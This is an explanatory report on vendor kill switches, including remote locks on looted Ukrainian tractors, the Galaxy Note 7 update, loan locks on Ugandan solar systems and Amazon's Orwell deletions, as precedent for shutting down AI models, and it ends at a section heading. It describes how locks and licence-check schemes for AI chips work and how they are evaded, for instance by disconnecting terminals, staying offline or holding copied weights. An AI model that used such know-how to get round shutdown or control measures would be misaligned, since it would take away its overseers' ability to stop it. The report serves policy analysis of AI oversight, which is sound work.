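# Vendor kill switches in other technologies as precedent for remotely disabling AI models

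## What a vendor kill switch is and why it matters for AI models

A vendor kill switch is any means a supplier has to stop a product from working after the customer has it. The product can be a car, a phone, a computer program or a fighter aircraft. The supplier may send a command or stop providing something the product needs.

Industry has long used emergency stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026) cites the systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. The plant's operator controls those systems, whereas a vendor kill switch is controlled by the supplier, who has usually been paid already and may be in another country.

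Suppliers gained this power when they put software and a network connection into ordinary goods. Tusikov (2019), in *Regulation through "bricking"*, describes such goods as "tethered" to their makers, a term from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. A tethered product's software exchanges data with the maker's servers, in some cases several times a day, and receives instructions from them. The customer owns the hardware but has only a licence to use the software, on the maker's terms. "Bricking" a device colloquially means making it as useless as a brick, but Tusikov uses the word whenever a maker deliberately impairs a product by interrupting its software.

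A vendor's remote control over a product can also help customers. As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Tesla remotely increased the battery capacity of its customers' cars so that they could drive further in the evacuation. Some weeks later, owners who did not pay to keep the extra capacity lost it. A manufacturer with this kind of access could reduce a car's range just as easily.

The order to disable a product can also come from outside the supplier. In 2006 a Texas court, in a patent suit brought by the video-recorder company TiVo, ordered the satellite broadcaster EchoStar to disable recorders that its customers already owned. A court or government that cannot disable a product itself may be able to order the company that controls it to do so.

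### The four working parts

A kill switch that works by command needs four things: a way to identify the unit to stop, a channel that reaches it, proof that the command is genuine, and a mechanism in the product to carry it out. The service that lets people lock or erase a lost Android phone has all four. Google can identify the phone because its owner signed it in to a Google account. The owner logs in to that account to give the command, which travels over the internet, and software on the phone carries it out. A thief needs to defeat only one of these parts, for example by signing the phone out before the owner reacts or by keeping it off the internet.

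Vehicles and heavy machinery receive remote commands through telematics, a radio link that also reports their position and condition. In *Kill Switches and Remote Control*, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that OnStar, General Motors' in-car service, would soon let police shut off an engine remotely, and that buses were getting the same capability.

Proof that a command came from the supplier protects the customer as much as the supplier, since a product that accepts any command will also accept a forged one. In the Benton Institute's *Google as Benevolent Dictator Yanks Smartphone Apps With Kill Switch*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a hacker could use the phone companies' app-removal tools to spread a virus. Some AI chip designs guard against forgery more carefully. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a chip that computes only while it holds a valid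 licence. The chip first sends out nonces, numbers used only once, so that nobody can record an old licence and reuse it. This requires about 10 kilobytes of data to leave the building, which the paper acknowledges may worry operators of data centres that have no outside connection.

The component that carries out the shutdown command is the hardest part to defend because it is in the customer's possession, and anyone with enough skill and time can try to remove it. The same chip design addresses this by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that removing any one of them gains an attacker little. These blocks have to be built in at the factory. New AI chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the ones already in use.

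### Four ways to stop a product

A remote lock is a command that stops a device from starting or running until the supplier unlocks it. Samsung, for example, can disable stolen televisions. The technology site Digital Trends welcomed this power because it would slow thieves down. Because a lock can be reversed, a mistake does less harm.

Remote deletion is a command that removes a file or program from a customer's device. Customers commonly use it to erase a lost phone, but suppliers can use it too. Google and Apple can delete apps they consider harmful from customers' phones. According to the Benton Institute summary, there is no standard definition of "harmful", and no rule requires the companies to disclose when they do so.

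Withholding support means disabling a product slowly by stopping the updates, data, parts or repairs it needs. Fitbit bought the smartwatch maker Pebble in December 2016, ended software support for Pebble watches in June 2018 and encouraged their owners to move to Fitbit products. Updates also include security patches, so a product that no longer gets them becomes steadily less safe even while it still runs.

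A service cut-off disables a product by blocking its access to a network or server that the supplier runs. Nest, Google's sister company, did this to the Revolv hub, which let a household control its lights, thermostats and garage doors from one place. Nest bought the business in 2014 and shut down the service behind the hub in May 2016. The hardware was undamaged, but Tusikov quotes an owner whose security lights would no longer react to motion. Nest offered refunds.

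These methods overlap in practice. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* cites reports that some Nest thermostats kept sending data to the company's servers after their owners could no longer control them remotely.

The most important difference is whether the supplier has to send the product a command. A remote lock or deletion works only if the command arrives, so a customer who blocks the command keeps the product. A supplier can withhold support or cut off a service without sending anything, so a firewall can't prevent it. The harm to the customer then depends on how much the product relies on outside support or services.

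### What happens when the customer disconnects

Engineers call a product fail-open if it keeps working when it cannot reach its supplier, and fail-closed if it stops. The lost phone is fail-open, since a thief who keeps it offline can go on using whatever works without a connection. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggests a fail-closed design in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, for which Hall interviewed him for Scientific American in September 2026. Every data-centre chip would have a keep-alive signal built in, and would operate only if a message from the authorities arrived each minute.

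Customers do not always know which kind they have bought. Tom's Hardware reports that an engineer's robot vacuum cleaner stopped working after he blocked it from contacting the servers that collected its data. Technicians reset it and it ran normally on their open network, but it failed again on his. He found that a kill command had been issued, though he could not tell whether a person had sent it as a punishment or an automatic rule had triggered it. If the command came from outside, he had blocked only part of the vendor's access. The effect on him was the same as with a fail-closed product. He got the vacuum running again only by adding his own hardware and writing software to run it offline.

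Suppliers usually make a product fail-closed with a licence check, which tests at intervals whether the supplier still permits the product to run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a proposal for security hardware on AI chips, that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block any message that tells it to stop, but cannot forge a licence renewal as long as the cryptography holds. To disable the chip, the supplier or regulator therefore withholds the renewal, and the chip stops when its current licence runs out.

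The interval determines how fast the switch works. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips that stop working unless they install a firmware update every three months. On that schedule, an owner who had just updated could keep using the chips for nearly three months after the authority decided to disable them. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would act almost at once, but a brief network fault would also halt every chip that depended on the signal.

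A fail-closed product does not have to stop working completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance. Petrie and colleagues consider a fallback list of permitted computations, which they compare to a bill of rights, so that the licence issuer cannot block everything. Both ideas respond to the worry that a customer who accepts a fail-closed product depends on the supplier's goodwill, its solvency and its government. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main objection to remotely disabling chips is political, because many states would not accept that much leverage in one place.

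### Model weights and where they run

Training an AI model produces its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. On its own, the file has none of the four working parts of a kill switch: a serial number that distinguishes one copy from another, a channel to its maker, a way to check commands, and a way to carry them out. Any control has to come from the software, chips or network around the file.

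Researchers have proposed ways to add kill switches to AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would run only on authorised chips or after an oversight body had released a key. There is little prospect of disabling an unencrypted file that has already left the developer's control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtains the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the altered model at scale. Unlike a looted tractor, the file can be copied any number of times without loss of quality.

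So the location of a copy matters a great deal, and there are five places where one can run.

The simplest case is hosted access, in which customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud partner's computers. The developer can end that access with a service cut-off. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable."

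The second place is a cloud partner. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each developer's models run in a dedicated account inside AWS that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* directs customers who prefer a service that Anthropic operates to a separate product, also on AWS. Customers may notice little difference between the two, but a different company runs each. Feldgoise and colleagues point out more generally that the party with technical control over a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

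The third is a company's own data centre, which covers two different arrangements. In the first, the customer supplies the space and power, and the vendor's system runs on site. On 2 December 2026 Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude models could run this way for the first time, on machines that AWS installs and operates. Prompts and answers stay inside the building. Amazon lists the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested organisations. In *Claude on-premises*, written for the German trade site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) accepts that this keeps the customer's data away from the supplier but finds that it makes the customer no more independent. Neither company describes running the system without a network, and neither has indicated that a customer may own the weights or take them elsewhere. If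 the terms change or an export ban is imposed, the customer does not decide what happens. In the second arrangement, a company downloads an open model, one whose developer has published the weights, and runs it on its own machines. Cornelißen recommends this to anyone who needs to keep operating if a supplier is unwilling to serve them or is barred from doing so.

Fourth, developers now compress capable models to run on personal devices. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats such local use as a condition under which a commercial provider's controls become less effective. When a model runs locally, no intermediary can refuse the user's request.

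The last place is a government network cut off from the internet, or "air-gapped". Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes an arrangement that lets US agencies train NVIDIA's open models on isolated systems and keep ownership of the resulting weights. Closed models run on such networks too. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reported that Anthropic has told a federal appeals court it has no kill switch once the Pentagon has deployed its technology there.

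A popular model may be in several of these places at once, held by people who have never dealt with one another. Shutting down the developer's own servers would leave copies elsewhere running. Vermeer calls a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do", and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) predicts that it will be very difficult to prevent the use of powerful weights once they are public. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would nonetheless require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

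Being able to reach a model is only part of the difficulty of shutting it down. Someone has to decide to act, perhaps before the facts are known, and Vermeer doubts that a company would willingly bear the commercial cost of shutting down its own system. Customers will also have opinions about a shutdown, and some will have prepared for one. Suppliers of farm machinery, electronic books, satellite links and weapons have already faced similar problems, with products that were mostly easier to find and harder to copy than AI models. Their experience bears on three questions that AI developers and governments have yet to settle: whether an attempt to stop a model everywhere would work, how customers would react, and what they would do beforehand to prevent it.

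## Locking machines over a data link: looted tractors, recalled phones and unpaid loans

The best-known remote lock of recent years stopped combine harvesters that Russian soldiers had stolen in Ukraine. Russian forces occupied the southern city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, soldiers took two combines, a tractor and a seeder from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there, then came back for everything else. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report of 1 May 2022, counted 27 stolen machines worth nearly $5 million.

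Some of the machines went only to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves could not turn the harvesters on because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN's contact said the equipment seemed to be standing unused on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital, and that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to get around the lock. If that failed, they could still sell the harvesters for parts.

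Almost all of this comes from one local businessman, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. A Facebook post by Melitopol's mayor, Ivan Fedorov, supports parts of the story. He wrote on 5 April, nearly four weeks before CNN's report, that looters had taken more than €1.5 million of machinery from two dealers and that GPS showed it in Crimea and Chechnya. Ukrainska Pravda's *Property of Melitopol shops looted by invaders found in Crimea and Chechnya* (2022) reported the post. Fedorov did not mention a lock, and his figure is much lower than CNN's, perhaps because the looting was still going on.

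The German broadcaster DW reported that the dealer had posted about the thefts several times on Facebook. Väderstad, a Swedish company whose equipment was among the loot, commented under those posts that a remote lock was keeping the machines from working. A named manufacturer is a better source than an anonymous contact, but DW does not make clear whether Väderstad meant only its own equipment or all the stolen machines.

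The accounts disagree about who sent the command. The Washington Times (2022) credited the dealership, while Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the manufacturer. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), in the security magazine CSO, first credits "unidentified Ukrainians" and later the dealership. The Drive (2022) noticed that the reports did not identify who was responsible and asked Deere, which had not replied before publication. iVT International adds that the loot included combines made by Claas, a Deere competitor. If so, Deere's system probably could not have locked all the stolen machines.

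It is also unclear how many of the 27 machines the lock stopped. Reichenberger reported in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, an article for a farming news service, that only some had been out of action. He had asked the major manufacturers about the condition of the stolen equipment, but they had not answered by his deadline.

Later coverage does not seem to have established whether the consultants succeeded. Official help would have become harder to find anyway, because John Deere suspended shipments to Russia after the invasion and did not renew its Russian dealers' contracts in November 2022. On the available evidence, the lock kept the thieves from using some expensive harvesters for a time, but nobody has reported that the dealer got any of them back.

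As a precedent, Melitopol is also an unusually easy case. The machines came from a dealer's premises, so they were probably unsold stock, and no paying customer lost anything. The people locked out had no right to the machines. The dealer, the manufacturer and the Ukrainian public all wanted the same result, which is rare when a supplier disables a product.

### How a telematics lock works

None of the reports explains how the Melitopol lock worked. The usual steps can be inferred from published descriptions of Deere's telematics and other companies' locks, although Deere's lock may differ in detail.

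Remote locking starts with a terminal, a unit on the machine with a mobile connection. John Deere's *JDLink™ Subscription Terms & Conditions* (2020), the contract for its telematics service in Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States, links each terminal to one customer's account. The terminal frequently sends data about the machine to cloud servers. Depending on the subscription, a dealer can also use this connection to diagnose faults, service the machine remotely and install new software. The customer owns the machine but not the SIM card in the terminal. John Deere's *telematics data sheet* (2021) describes a gateway of this kind, which combines satellite positioning, a mobile connection and a link to the machine's internal network. The company can reprogram the gateway over the air.

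The owner needs to know that a machine has gone and where it is. According to DW, the Melitopol machines had geofencing, a virtual boundary that lets the owner see when a machine has left its permitted area. A GPS receiver calculates its position but doesn't transmit it, so the owner learns the position only if the terminal sends it over a mobile network. The tracks into Chechnya therefore imply that at least some terminals still had power and a signal hundreds of miles from Melitopol, and that the thieves had not removed or blocked the equipment on those machines that could receive a lock command.

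Someone with the right login then gives the command. Bobcat, which makes loaders and excavators, lets the machine's owner do this. According to Heavy Equipment Guide, an owner who suspects unauthorised use logs in to a website or app, finds the machine and chooses to disable the engine. The command then travels to the terminal over the telematics link.

*Remote machinery fleet control*, a page by the telematics equipment maker Technoton, describes how a remote command can stop a vehicle from starting. The vehicle's terminal turns the command into a message on the CAN bus, the network connecting the vehicle's electronic parts. A converter turns that message into an electrical signal, which operates a relay, a switch that opens or closes the circuit of whichever component the owner wants to control. If the relay interrupts the starting circuit, the engine will not start. A second command reverses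 the process once the threat of theft has passed. A manufacturer may not need an added relay, since it also supplies the engine's electronics and can program them to prevent the engine from starting.

Disabling a running engine requires more care, because a heavy machine that stops suddenly can hurt someone. Bobcat's command prevents an engine that is off from starting, but it only slows a running engine, so much that the machine almost stops. Technoton's equipment can also shut down a running engine.

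The simplest way for a thief to defeat such a lock is to disconnect the terminal or its antenna before the command arrives. Moving the machine far away may also be enough, because Deere's contract does not guarantee mobile coverage and allows customers to use the service only in countries on the company's list. The subscription also expires after two years unless the customer signs a new one, and the terminal then sends no new data.

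If the command does get through, the thief can still attack the part that carries it out. Someone who finds a relay can wire around it. Electronic controls are harder to defeat but not immune. At the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2022, the security researcher Sick Codes showed a Deere tractor display that he had taken over and made to run the video game Doom. He said in The Record's *Q & A* that the first attempt took a while but that he could now do it in about an hour. He needed physical access to the hardware. Deere replied that no company can protect a device from a researcher with unlimited physical access and time. The people holding the harvesters near Grozny had both access and time, though starting a locked engine is a different task from taking over a display.

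### The phone update that Verizon would not send

The owners of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 had paid for their phones and done nothing wrong. Samsung recalled the phone in 2016 because its batteries could catch fire, and stopped making it after replacement phones caught fire too. Most owners returned theirs for a refund or another model. That December, Samsung announced a software update that would stop the phones still in use in the United States from charging, so each would work only until its battery ran down.

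Unlike a lock on a tractor, this was meant to be permanent. But it depended on the same kind of channel, which Samsung did not fully control in the United States, where mobile carriers distribute software updates for the phones they sell. Verizon, one of the largest carriers, said it would not distribute this update. Its reason was also safety, because a customer with no other phone might be unable to call for help during the Christmas travel season. Verizon relented and sent out the update in January 2017.

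Both companies had a reasonable case. A burning battery endangers people near the phone as well as its owner, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the owner alone. But an owner whose phone stops working on a journey may be in more immediate danger than one whose phone has a small chance of catching fire. The episode matters as a precedent because Verizon could hold up the update for several weeks, even though Samsung had made the phone, written the update and concluded that the phone was too dangerous to use.

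When a product has such an intermediary, the manufacturer can shut it down only if the intermediary agrees to help or is forced to. AWS is a similar intermediary for AI developers whose models it runs in accounts the developers cannot enter.

### Locks on unpaid loans

Lenders routinely use remote locks. A lender usually protects itself with collateral, property that it can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. This works badly when the property is cheap and the borrower lives far away, because collecting it may cost more than it is worth. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) studies a substitute in which the lender leaves the property where it is and turns it off until the borrower pays. The lender recovers nothing by turning it off, but the borrower loses the use of something valuable and so has a reason to pay.

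Their model makes the incentive precise. Let *v* be what the product's services are worth to a household, *p* the payment due, and λ (lambda) the fraction of *v* that the lock takes away, from 0 for no lock to 1 for a complete one. A household that has the money will pay if

λ*v* ≥ *p*.

With a complete lock, the household pays whenever the services are worth at least the price. If the lock removes only half their value, the household pays only when they are worth at least twice the price. For example, if these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the price is 0.3, 70% of the households that can afford it will pay under a complete lock, and 40% under a lock that removes half the value.

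Some households cannot pay at all. If *q* is the probability that a household loses its income, and *F*(*x*) is the share of households that value the services at less than *x*, the probability of repayment is

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *F*(*p*/λ)).

A stronger lock raises the second factor but not the first. If a household has no money, locking its equipment cuts off its electricity without getting the lender paid. The strongest lock is therefore not necessarily the best one in the model. Past a certain point, the harm to households that could not have paid can outweigh the benefit of getting more people to repay, and a partial or lenient lock is better overall.

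Gertler and colleagues tested the idea in Uganda with Fenix International, then the country's largest supplier of home solar systems. Fenix's most popular system produced 10 watts, enough to run lamps and a radio and charge phones. Most customers made a small down payment and then frequent small payments from their mobile phones. If a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next one arrived.

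The experiment offered a second loan, for school fees, to customers who had already paid for their solar systems. The loan was 300,000 Ugandan shillings, about $81, or roughly 6% of an average household's yearly income. Borrowers put down a deposit of about $13, had seven free days of light and then owed 3,000 shillings a day for 100 days. In May 2019 the researchers sent a text message to all 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested.

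The researchers randomly divided these 3,300 into four groups. They offered one group a loan with the lock, and another the same loan without it. A third group was also offered the loan with the lock, but those who accepted learned afterwards that the lock would not apply. The fourth group received no offer. In all, Fenix made 1,031 loans.

A lock may make the same borrower more likely to pay, or it may discourage people who expect to default from borrowing at all. The surprise in the third group makes it possible to measure these two effects separately, because borrowers in that group had accepted the threat of a lock but never faced it. Comparing them with borrowers who did face it shows how the threat changes behaviour, and comparing them with people who never heard of a lock shows how it changes who borrows.

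| | Without the lock | With the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the loan offer | 51% | 44% |
| Share of principal repaid after 100 days | 46% | 59% |
| Share of principal repaid after 150 days | 57% | 70% |
| Borrowers who had repaid in full after 200 days | 47% | 66% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from changed behaviour and one-third from the change in who borrowed, though the second estimate was not statistically significant. Fenix initially put some borrowers on the wrong contract, which affected 16% of loans but only 6% of loan days. The repayment estimates adjust for this error.

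The lock did not make the loans profitable. Fenix's monthly return was −3.7% on locked loans and −6.9% on the others. The experiment had admitted riskier customers than Fenix normally accepted and lent them more. Fenix's earlier school-fee loans, which also had locks, had returned 5.1% a month. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates that the lock raised the lender's return by 49 percentage points, compared with 38 in the working paper. On either figure, a lock helps a lender that already chooses its borrowers carefully, but it is no substitute for screening them.

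Households benefited from the credit. Among families offered a loan, with or without the lock, school enrolment rose from 88% to 91%, and spending on each child's schooling rose by 26%. But the median household with a locked loan spent 50 of the first 200 days without power from its system. Families may have chosen some of those days, since they could skip a payment when they did not need electricity without losing the system for good, but other days were plainly a hardship. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes a borrower named Harima who had understood and agreed to the terms, and who felt ashamed on the nights she spent in the dark. Her provider could give her only a few more days to pay.

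This is much better evidence than anything from Melitopol, but it shows only that the threat of a lock changes how paying customers behave. The borrowers had already paid off one loan on the same equipment, and many wanted to remain eligible for more credit, so they had far less reason to break the lock than a thief with a $300,000 harvester.

Lenders use the same method on more expensive goods. The San Francisco company PayJoy locks smartphones in Mexico and elsewhere. In the United States, lenders have put starter-interrupt devices, which can prevent a car from starting, in more than two million vehicles. Courts can limit how lenders use them.

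### Who else can use the channel

In *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2022) argues that people who enjoyed the Melitopol story missed its lesson, which is that anyone who can "pressure, hack, or convince" John Deere can disable any Deere tractor anywhere. A manufacturer can't know in advance which tractors will be stolen, so to lock those it has to build the lock into all of them. Russian hackers, who had already attacked Ukrainian infrastructure, could then use it to disable Ukrainian farmers' tractors.

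Doctorow also disputes the purpose of the locks, arguing that Deere built them to control American farmers, who have campaigned for the right to repair their own machines and sometimes install modified software to do so. The purpose does not affect the security argument, because a lock that a company installs purely to deter thieves gives an intruder the same power.

One of Doctorow's examples is a 2010 intrusion at Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin. The dealership had fitted cars with devices that could stop them from starting or sound their horns if the buyer fell behind on payments. A former employee got into the control system with a colleague's login and disabled more than 100 cars. Their owners could not drive to work, or could not silence their horns.

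The intruder's commands came from the dealer's own system, so the cars accepted them, and he did not have to break any device or forge any command. Checking that a command comes from the supplier therefore protects customers only as well as the supplier protects its passwords. The damage was limited to one dealer's customers, and the dealership could undo it once staff understood the cause.

A far larger attack hit Viasat, an American satellite internet company, on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The attackers entered the network Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working in Ukraine and other European countries, and Viasat had to ship many replacements. A German wind-turbine operator lost remote contact with thousands of turbines. Western governments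 later attributed the attack to Russia.

The Viasat case supports and extends Doctorow's main point. The attackers used an ordinary management channel, which any supplier needs to maintain equipment remotely, and did not need a purpose-built kill switch. Removing a tractor's lock function would therefore not remove the danger as long as the manufacturer can still change the tractor's software remotely. An attacker could also use that access to do something harder to reverse than a lock.

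John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, is less worried. He told CSO that attackers could do serious harm only by breaking into one of the large manufacturers, and that even then they would have to go farm by farm, which is inefficient. He is probably right that the manufacturer is the main target. But the Viasat attackers reached many customers at once after taking control of the management network, which weakens his claim that an attack would have to go farm by farm. It is not publicly known whether Deere's network would allow the same. Sick Codes's demonstration does not show whether it would, since he had physical access to the hardware he worked on, and Deere said he had put no customer's or dealer's equipment at risk.

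Fulton also argues that the ability to find and disable stolen equipment is worth having. Theft of farm machinery is common around the world, according to DW, and insurers recommend GPS tracking. Lenders also lose money when borrowers default, and they pass the cost on or stop lending to people they cannot collect from. Doctorow accepts that locks make stolen goods somewhat less valuable to thieves, but thinks the risk of a mass shutdown is much more serious. The two kinds of harm are hard to compare because thefts and defaults happen constantly and cost a moderate amount each time, while an attack on a whole fleet may never happen but could ruin a harvest.

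A supplier can keep the lock and reduce the risk by cancelling shared logins, requiring two people to approve a command, and limiting how many machines one account can disable in a day. A daily limit would have stopped the Texas intruder after a few cars. Even a strict limit would rarely hinder the response to a genuine theft, since one like that at Melitopol involves tens of machines. Such limits have to cover software updates as well as locks, or an attacker will use the updates instead. John Deere's *Building Digital Security into Autonomous Tractors* describes a programme in which security specialists assess the risk of malicious remote access and software engineers change the code in response.

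These precautions work against hackers and dishonest employees. They do much less against pressure, the first item on Doctorow's list, because a company acting under orders can approve the command and raise its own limits. Letting the owner control the lock, as Bobcat does, helps only partly. The owner's command still passes through a system that Bobcat runs, and a court or government with authority over Bobcat could order the company to send a lock command itself.

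## Deleting books and apps from customers' devices

Remote deletion leaves the rest of the device working, unlike a lock on the whole machine, so customers may not notice until they look for what was deleted. Amazon deleted novels by George Orwell from customers' Kindle e-readers in 2009, and Google used much the same technique to delete malicious apps from Android phones in 2011. Two Amazon customers sued the company, while most of Google's customers seem to have accepted the deletions.

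### The Orwell deletions

In 2009, the Kindle connected to Amazon's store over a mobile network, so its owner could buy books without a computer. Outside companies could add books to the store through a self-service function. *Amazon Erases Orwell Books From Kindle* (Stone, 2009) reported that one company had used this function to sell *1984* and *Animal Farm* without the rights. *Unauthorized Orwell Works Pulled From Kindle* (Versteegh, 2009) identified the company as MobileReference.

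After the rights holder complained, Amazon withdrew the editions from sale around 16 July 2009, deleted the copies it had already sold, and refunded the buyers. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* dates the complaint to June, but that date is doubtful because the article also places Amazon's apology and the lawsuit in June, although both happened in July.

The customers' legal complaint, *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2009), describes Amazon's messages to one buyer, Antoine Bruguier of California, who had paid $3.20 for *1984* in April. At 3:17 p.m. on 16 July, Amazon emailed him to confirm a refund he had not asked for. At 11:44 p.m., a second email mentioned "a problem" with the book and said that the Kindle would remove it once its wireless connection was on. Bruguier replied that he liked the book and wanted to keep it. Customer service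 answered that it could offer no "additional insight or action". Amazon did not tell him that it had lacked the right to sell the book until 10:37 p.m. on 17 July, 31 hours after the first email. He then asked for an edition that Amazon did have the right to sell, and received a form letter.

Justin Gawronski, a high-school student in Michigan, had bought his copy for 99 cents for summer homework. He read about the deletions online and switched on his Kindle on 20 July. The book opened at the page he had last read and disappeared moments later. His notes survived in a separate file, but they no longer pointed to any passage, so a note to remember "this paragraph" for his thesis was useless.

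Gawronski still had the book four days after Amazon began deleting it because the command had not yet reached his Kindle. The device was fail-open, so an owner who left the wireless off could have kept reading. Amazon's second email to Bruguier had in effect explained how to avoid the deletion, but an owner who did this would lose the store and every other wireless function.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised on 23 July, calling the company's solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". Gawronski and Bruguier sued on 30 July and asked to represent everyone whose books Amazon had deleted, as well as all Kindle owners. They pointed out that the Kindle licence gave buyers the right to keep a "permanent copy" and that Amazon had never disclosed its ability to delete one. They also argued that the refund did not fully compensate them, since the Kindle edition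 of *1984* on sale that day cost $9.99, about ten times what Gawronski had paid.

Amazon offered to make amends on 3 September, according to Helft's *Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book* (2009). Its email, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Amazon Tries to Make Amends for Deletion of 1984 with Warm Words* (2009), gave customers a choice between getting the book back free of charge with their notes restored and taking $30 as a gift certificate or cheque. International Business Times' *Amazon settles Kindle lawsuit over 1984 copy* wrongly reports that they could have both.

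The offer also weakened the lawsuit. *Order of Dismissal* (Coughenour, 2009), the federal ruling that ended the case on 7 October, notes that the plaintiffs' own lawyers thought the offer had made a class action unlikely. They never asked the judge to certify one. AFP's *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009) reports from the settlement papers that Amazon had deleted the books from fewer than 2,000 Kindles. Paying each owner $30 would have cost less than $60,000 in total.

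Amazon paid $150,000 to settle the lawsuit. AFP reports that the money went to the plaintiffs' lawyers, who were to give part of it to charity, though some headlines reported that it went to the student. The settlement papers did not specify how much, if anything, the two plaintiffs would receive.

Amazon also promised not to delete books that customers had bought and used in the United States, with exceptions. InformationWeek lists them. Amazon may still delete a book if

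- the customer consents;
- the customer asks for a refund, or an electronic payment fails;
- a court orders the deletion;
- deletion is necessary to protect against malware.

Jared Newman of PC World, quoted by PogoWasRight, also lists orders from a regulatory body as an exception to the promise. The promise does not cover apps and other software, short-lived content such as blogs, or anything the publisher plans to replace with a newer version.

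In a passage quoted in the complaint, the journalist Farhad Manjoo argued that Amazon should give up the technical ability to delete books, so that no government could compel it to use that ability. Under the settlement, Amazon kept the ability but agreed to restrict its use. Because of the exception for orders, the danger that most worried Manjoo remains. The agreement bound only the named parties, so it is doubtful whether any other customer could enforce the restriction.

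### What Amazon can do to Kindle books now

Amazon appears to have kept its promise. The eBook Reader, a specialist blog, finds no evidence that the company has deleted purchased books from customers' accounts since 2009. In August 2025, CamilleScholtz, a user of the MobileRead forum, summed up a long discussion there about files on the devices themselves. Kindles that reconnected after a long time offline seemed to be removing files labelled as e-books rather than personal documents. Users inferred this and did not know how long a Kindle had to be offline before it happened. Their reports do not show that Amazon had decided to withdraw any particular book.

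The contract now gives customers much less than it did in 2009. Amazon's *Kindle Store Terms of Use* (2026), updated for American customers in October, no longer mentions a permanent copy. Buyers get a licence to view a book through Kindle software. Amazon may end a customer's right to use the service at any time, revoke access without a refund, and change or discontinue the service without notice. The terms do not expressly give Amazon the right to delete a downloaded book, but they would give a customer a weaker basis for a lawsuit than Gawronski and Bruguier had.

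British customers have stronger contractual protection than American ones. Under Amazon's *Kindle Store Terms of Use* (2022) for the United Kingdom, the company can also close an account for a serious breach, but it must let customers keep access to the books they have already bought. It must also warn them in writing before a change that makes the service materially worse. Amazon can evidently run the same store under stricter terms, so it has chosen to give American customers weaker protection.

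Closing an account can have much the same effect as deleting a library. In *Amazon Erroneously Locking Accounts, Making Kindle eBooks Inaccessible*, Groezinger (2024) collected complaints from December 2024 by customers who were locked out of their accounts and could not reach their purchases on Kindles or in Kindle apps. He treats the lockouts as mistakes, but that made little difference to customers, at least until Amazon corrected them.

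Amazon has made it harder for customers to keep copies that it can't delete remotely. Until 26 February 2025, customers could download purchased books to a computer and move them to a Kindle by cable. heise online's *Kindle* reports that Amazon ended this without giving a reason. According to a Verge report quoted in beSpacific's *Amazon removing the ability to download your purchased books* (2025), many Kindle owners probably didn't know about the function, but it was useful for making backups. In 2009, a reader with a backup on a computer could still have read *1984* after Amazon deleted it from their Kindle.

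On 20 May 2026, Amazon ended store access for Kindles released in 2012 or earlier. Turner's *Amazon no longer supporting older Kindle models* (2026) puts the number of devices at up to two million. Thurrott's *Older Amazon Kindle and Kindle Fire Devices Will Soon Lose Access* (2026) reports that books already on them stay readable. But Gray News' *Amazon to stop supporting older Kindle models in May* (2026) adds Amazon's warning that anyone who resets or deregisters such a Kindle will be unable to register it again "or use it in any way". An owner who resets one to fix a fault or prepare it for sale therefore loses both the books on it and the use of the device, without any command from Amazon.

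### How Google's command reached the phones

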